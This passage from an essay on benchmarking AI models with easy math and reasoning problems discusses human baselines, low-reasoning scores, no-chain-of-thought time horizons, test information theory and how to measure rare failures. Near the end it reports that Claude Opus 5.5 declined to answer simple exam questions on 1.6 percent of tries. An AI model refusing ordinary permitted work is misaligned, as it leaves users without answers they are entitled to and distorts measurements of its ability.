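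Kelly and colleagues chose questions that each tested one ability and that at least one of five to seven leading models got wrong in mid-2026. Reviewers also kept only questions that were simple to explain, that people could answer without expertise, and on which a failure would look absurd. Models would score higher on a random sample of easy questions, so these scores don't measure error rates in everyday use.

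Writing easy questions is evidently harder than it looks. People confirmed that 251 of the original questions were easy enough, but an audit then removed 115 of the families for ambiguity, wrong answers or mismatched variants.

We also don't know how well people would do on the same measure. Four people tried each original question with only pen and paper, and Kelly and colleagues kept the questions that at least three of them solved. On the final set, individuals were right 90.8 percent of the time. At that rate, a person would get four such questions all right only 68 percent of the time, if the results were independent. Nobody gave people the variants or asked them the same question repeatedly, so 85.8 percent may be well above what an ordinary person would manage.

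The exam covers little grade-school mathematics, with only 3 of its 136 families on general arithmetic. Those 3 belong to a group of 40 families on mathematics and symbols, most of which involve following formatting rules, rearranging text or sorting lists. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 98.3 percent on that group, and Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon each scored 97.5 percent, the equivalent of failing one family. Most of the wrong answers on the exam came from misreading pictures.

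SimpleBench, a text-based test of trick questions, shows a similar pattern. An early model, o1-preview, scored 41.7 percent, and Claude Fable has since scored 81.9 percent, just below the human baseline of 83.7 percent from nine participants. Its makers have crossed out their claim that people outperform every model.

### Where easy problems still separate models

Small models still often fail easy problems. On the 40 families about mathematics and symbols, GPT-6 Luna scored 30.0 percent and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 46.5 percent. Kelly and colleagues had a language model sort the wrong answers by cause. It attributed 132 failures to slips in carrying out a simple procedure in text, and the smallest models made 111 of these. In 42 of the 132, the model formulated the problem and calculated the result correctly, then wrote a different final answer. This kind of error would be hard to spot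 in a long proof.

GSM8K is also still useful for measuring how a change in training affects a small model. Mohsenvand, for instance, used it to find that arithmetic training had made Qwen3.5-0.8B worse at word problems. Both versions would probably have scored near zero on a competition test. Easy problems can also show what a model learns during training. Mishra and colleagues saw Pythia 12B learn kindergarten and first-grade skills partway through its training, when it could not have solved anything advanced.

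Strong models become easier to tell apart when they have less room to reason. Kelly and colleagues ran each model at its highest reasoning setting and again at a low one. These are scores on the families about mathematics and symbols, with the average number of reasoning tokens that each model wrote per question across the whole exam at the low setting:

| | Highest setting | Low setting | Tokens at low setting |
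|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 57.2% | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 55.1% | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 91.7% | 65 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 97.5% | 95.8% | 787 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 70.3% | 21.1% | 752 |

The two models that wrote almost no reasoning lost about 40 points. GPT-6 Astra lost less than one point while averaging 65 tokens, so a little reasoning can be enough for a strong model. Companies count tokens differently, but that can't explain a gap between 14 and 787 tokens. A model at the low setting can still write steps in its answer, so the setting isn't a pure test of answering without written steps.

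Greenblatt's 2025 experiment did rule out written steps, and the best model got only 53 percent of its arithmetic expressions right. Ward, Gould and Cairns Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, extended that work in 2026, with Greenblatt among their co-authors. They forced 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, to answer questions from 43 benchmarks without any reasoning first. For each model, they then estimated how long a question takes a person if the model gets half of such questions right:

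1. Collect or estimate the time that a person needs for each question.
2. Fit a curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of that time.
3. Read off the time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The figure for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes, and the figure had doubled roughly every year since 2019. The 95 percent interval for the doubling time is wide, from 167 to 691 days. Claude Opus 4.7 estimated many of the human times, and some of the questions test factual recall instead of reasoning.

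Most of these questions are harder than grade-school problems, and some involve programming or the use of tools, but people's speed on GSM8K allows a comparison. Zhang and colleagues found that people took about 3.7 minutes per GSM8K problem. If GPT-5.5's three-minute figure applied to such problems, the model would get somewhat fewer than half of them right without written steps. That estimate may be too low, since Qwen2.5 32B, a much weaker model, got 39.9 percent right in Kurtulush's experiment. Either way, GSM8K is probably far from saturated when models have to answer immediately.

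### The case for testing only with hard problems

Many researchers would reply that none of this matters much for the best models, because a test that every leading model passes can't show which one is strongest or what it can do that earlier ones couldn't. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) made this case when they introduced FrontierMath, a set of problems that typically take expert mathematicians hours or days. The leading models of the time had near-perfect scores on GSM8K and MATH but solved less than 2 percent of FrontierMath. That figure is long out of date, but it shows how poorly GSM8K scores reflected the models' limits. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), which presents Humanity's Last Exam, similarly argues that when models score above 90 percent on popular tests, researchers can learn less from those tests about the most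 advanced models.

A standard model from educational testing, which Kelly and colleagues used to choose the questions they published, makes the argument precise. The chance P that a solver of ability θ answers a question of difficulty d is

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(θ − d))),

where s is how sharply the question separates strong solvers from weak ones. The information that one answer gives about θ is s² × P × (1 − P). This is greatest when P is one half, where P × (1 − P) is 0.25. At P = 0.98 it is 0.0196, about 13 times smaller. For a model that solves 98 percent of GSM8K, the 1,319 test questions therefore say about as much about its ability as 100 equally sharp questions of the right difficulty would, and that is before allowing for label errors.

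The results from Vendrow and colleagues bear this out. They also cleaned a set of high-school mathematics questions from MMLU, and several models that were nearly level on GSM8K were far apart on it:

| | Errors on 274 GSM8K questions | Errors on 268 high-school questions |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (high effort) | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October) | 3 | 21 |
| GPT-4o (August) | 4 | 22 |

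The first column alone gives no reason to prefer o1. Easy problems also don't necessarily have better answer keys. The harder questions were cleaner, since Vendrow and colleagues had to remove only 2 of the original 270.

The argument is correct about the upper limit of ability, because a model with a perfect score on GSM8K could be able to do all of university mathematics or none of it. It is also correct about ranking the best models on ordinary word problems, at least when they can reason at length, since the sixth premise has failed in that case.

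Switching to harder problems helps only for a while, because models eventually score near 100 percent on those too. In the final standings on Vals AI's *MATH 500* page, recorded in January 2026, the top three models scored 96.4, 96.2 and 96.0 percent. The test has 500 competition problems, so first and third place differ by two problems.

Hard problems are also difficult to check. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems in its hardest collection, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted those problems. Checking a problem like the one about the cows in Mr. Sylas's stalls doesn't require that expertise, so a careful team can realistically correct the errors in a whole grade-school test.

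Requiring consistent answers can separate the best models again, though less than it appears from the raw scores. On *Humanity's First Exam*, Claude Opus 5.5 trails GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on single tries and by 29.4 on whole families. The gap grows more than fourfold, but its margin of error also nearly triples, from about 3 points to about 9, if the two scores are treated as independent. Some of the gap is also unrelated to reasoning, because Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer on 1.6 percent of tries, which lowered its family score by 4.4 points.

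Someone who needs a model to do simple sums without supervision needs to know how often it fails, which a score on research mathematics doesn't measure. Measuring a very low failure rate takes more questions than most tests have. If a model gets n independent questions all right, its true error rate is probably below about 3/n. A perfect score on the 274 corrected GSM8K questions would show only that the model fails less than about 1 percent of the time. Showing that it fails less than once in a thousand would take about 3,000 sound questions, all answered correctly. Templates can produce that many in seconds, but a model tends to get the questions from one template all right or all wrong, so the test would need many templates, and people would have to check each one.
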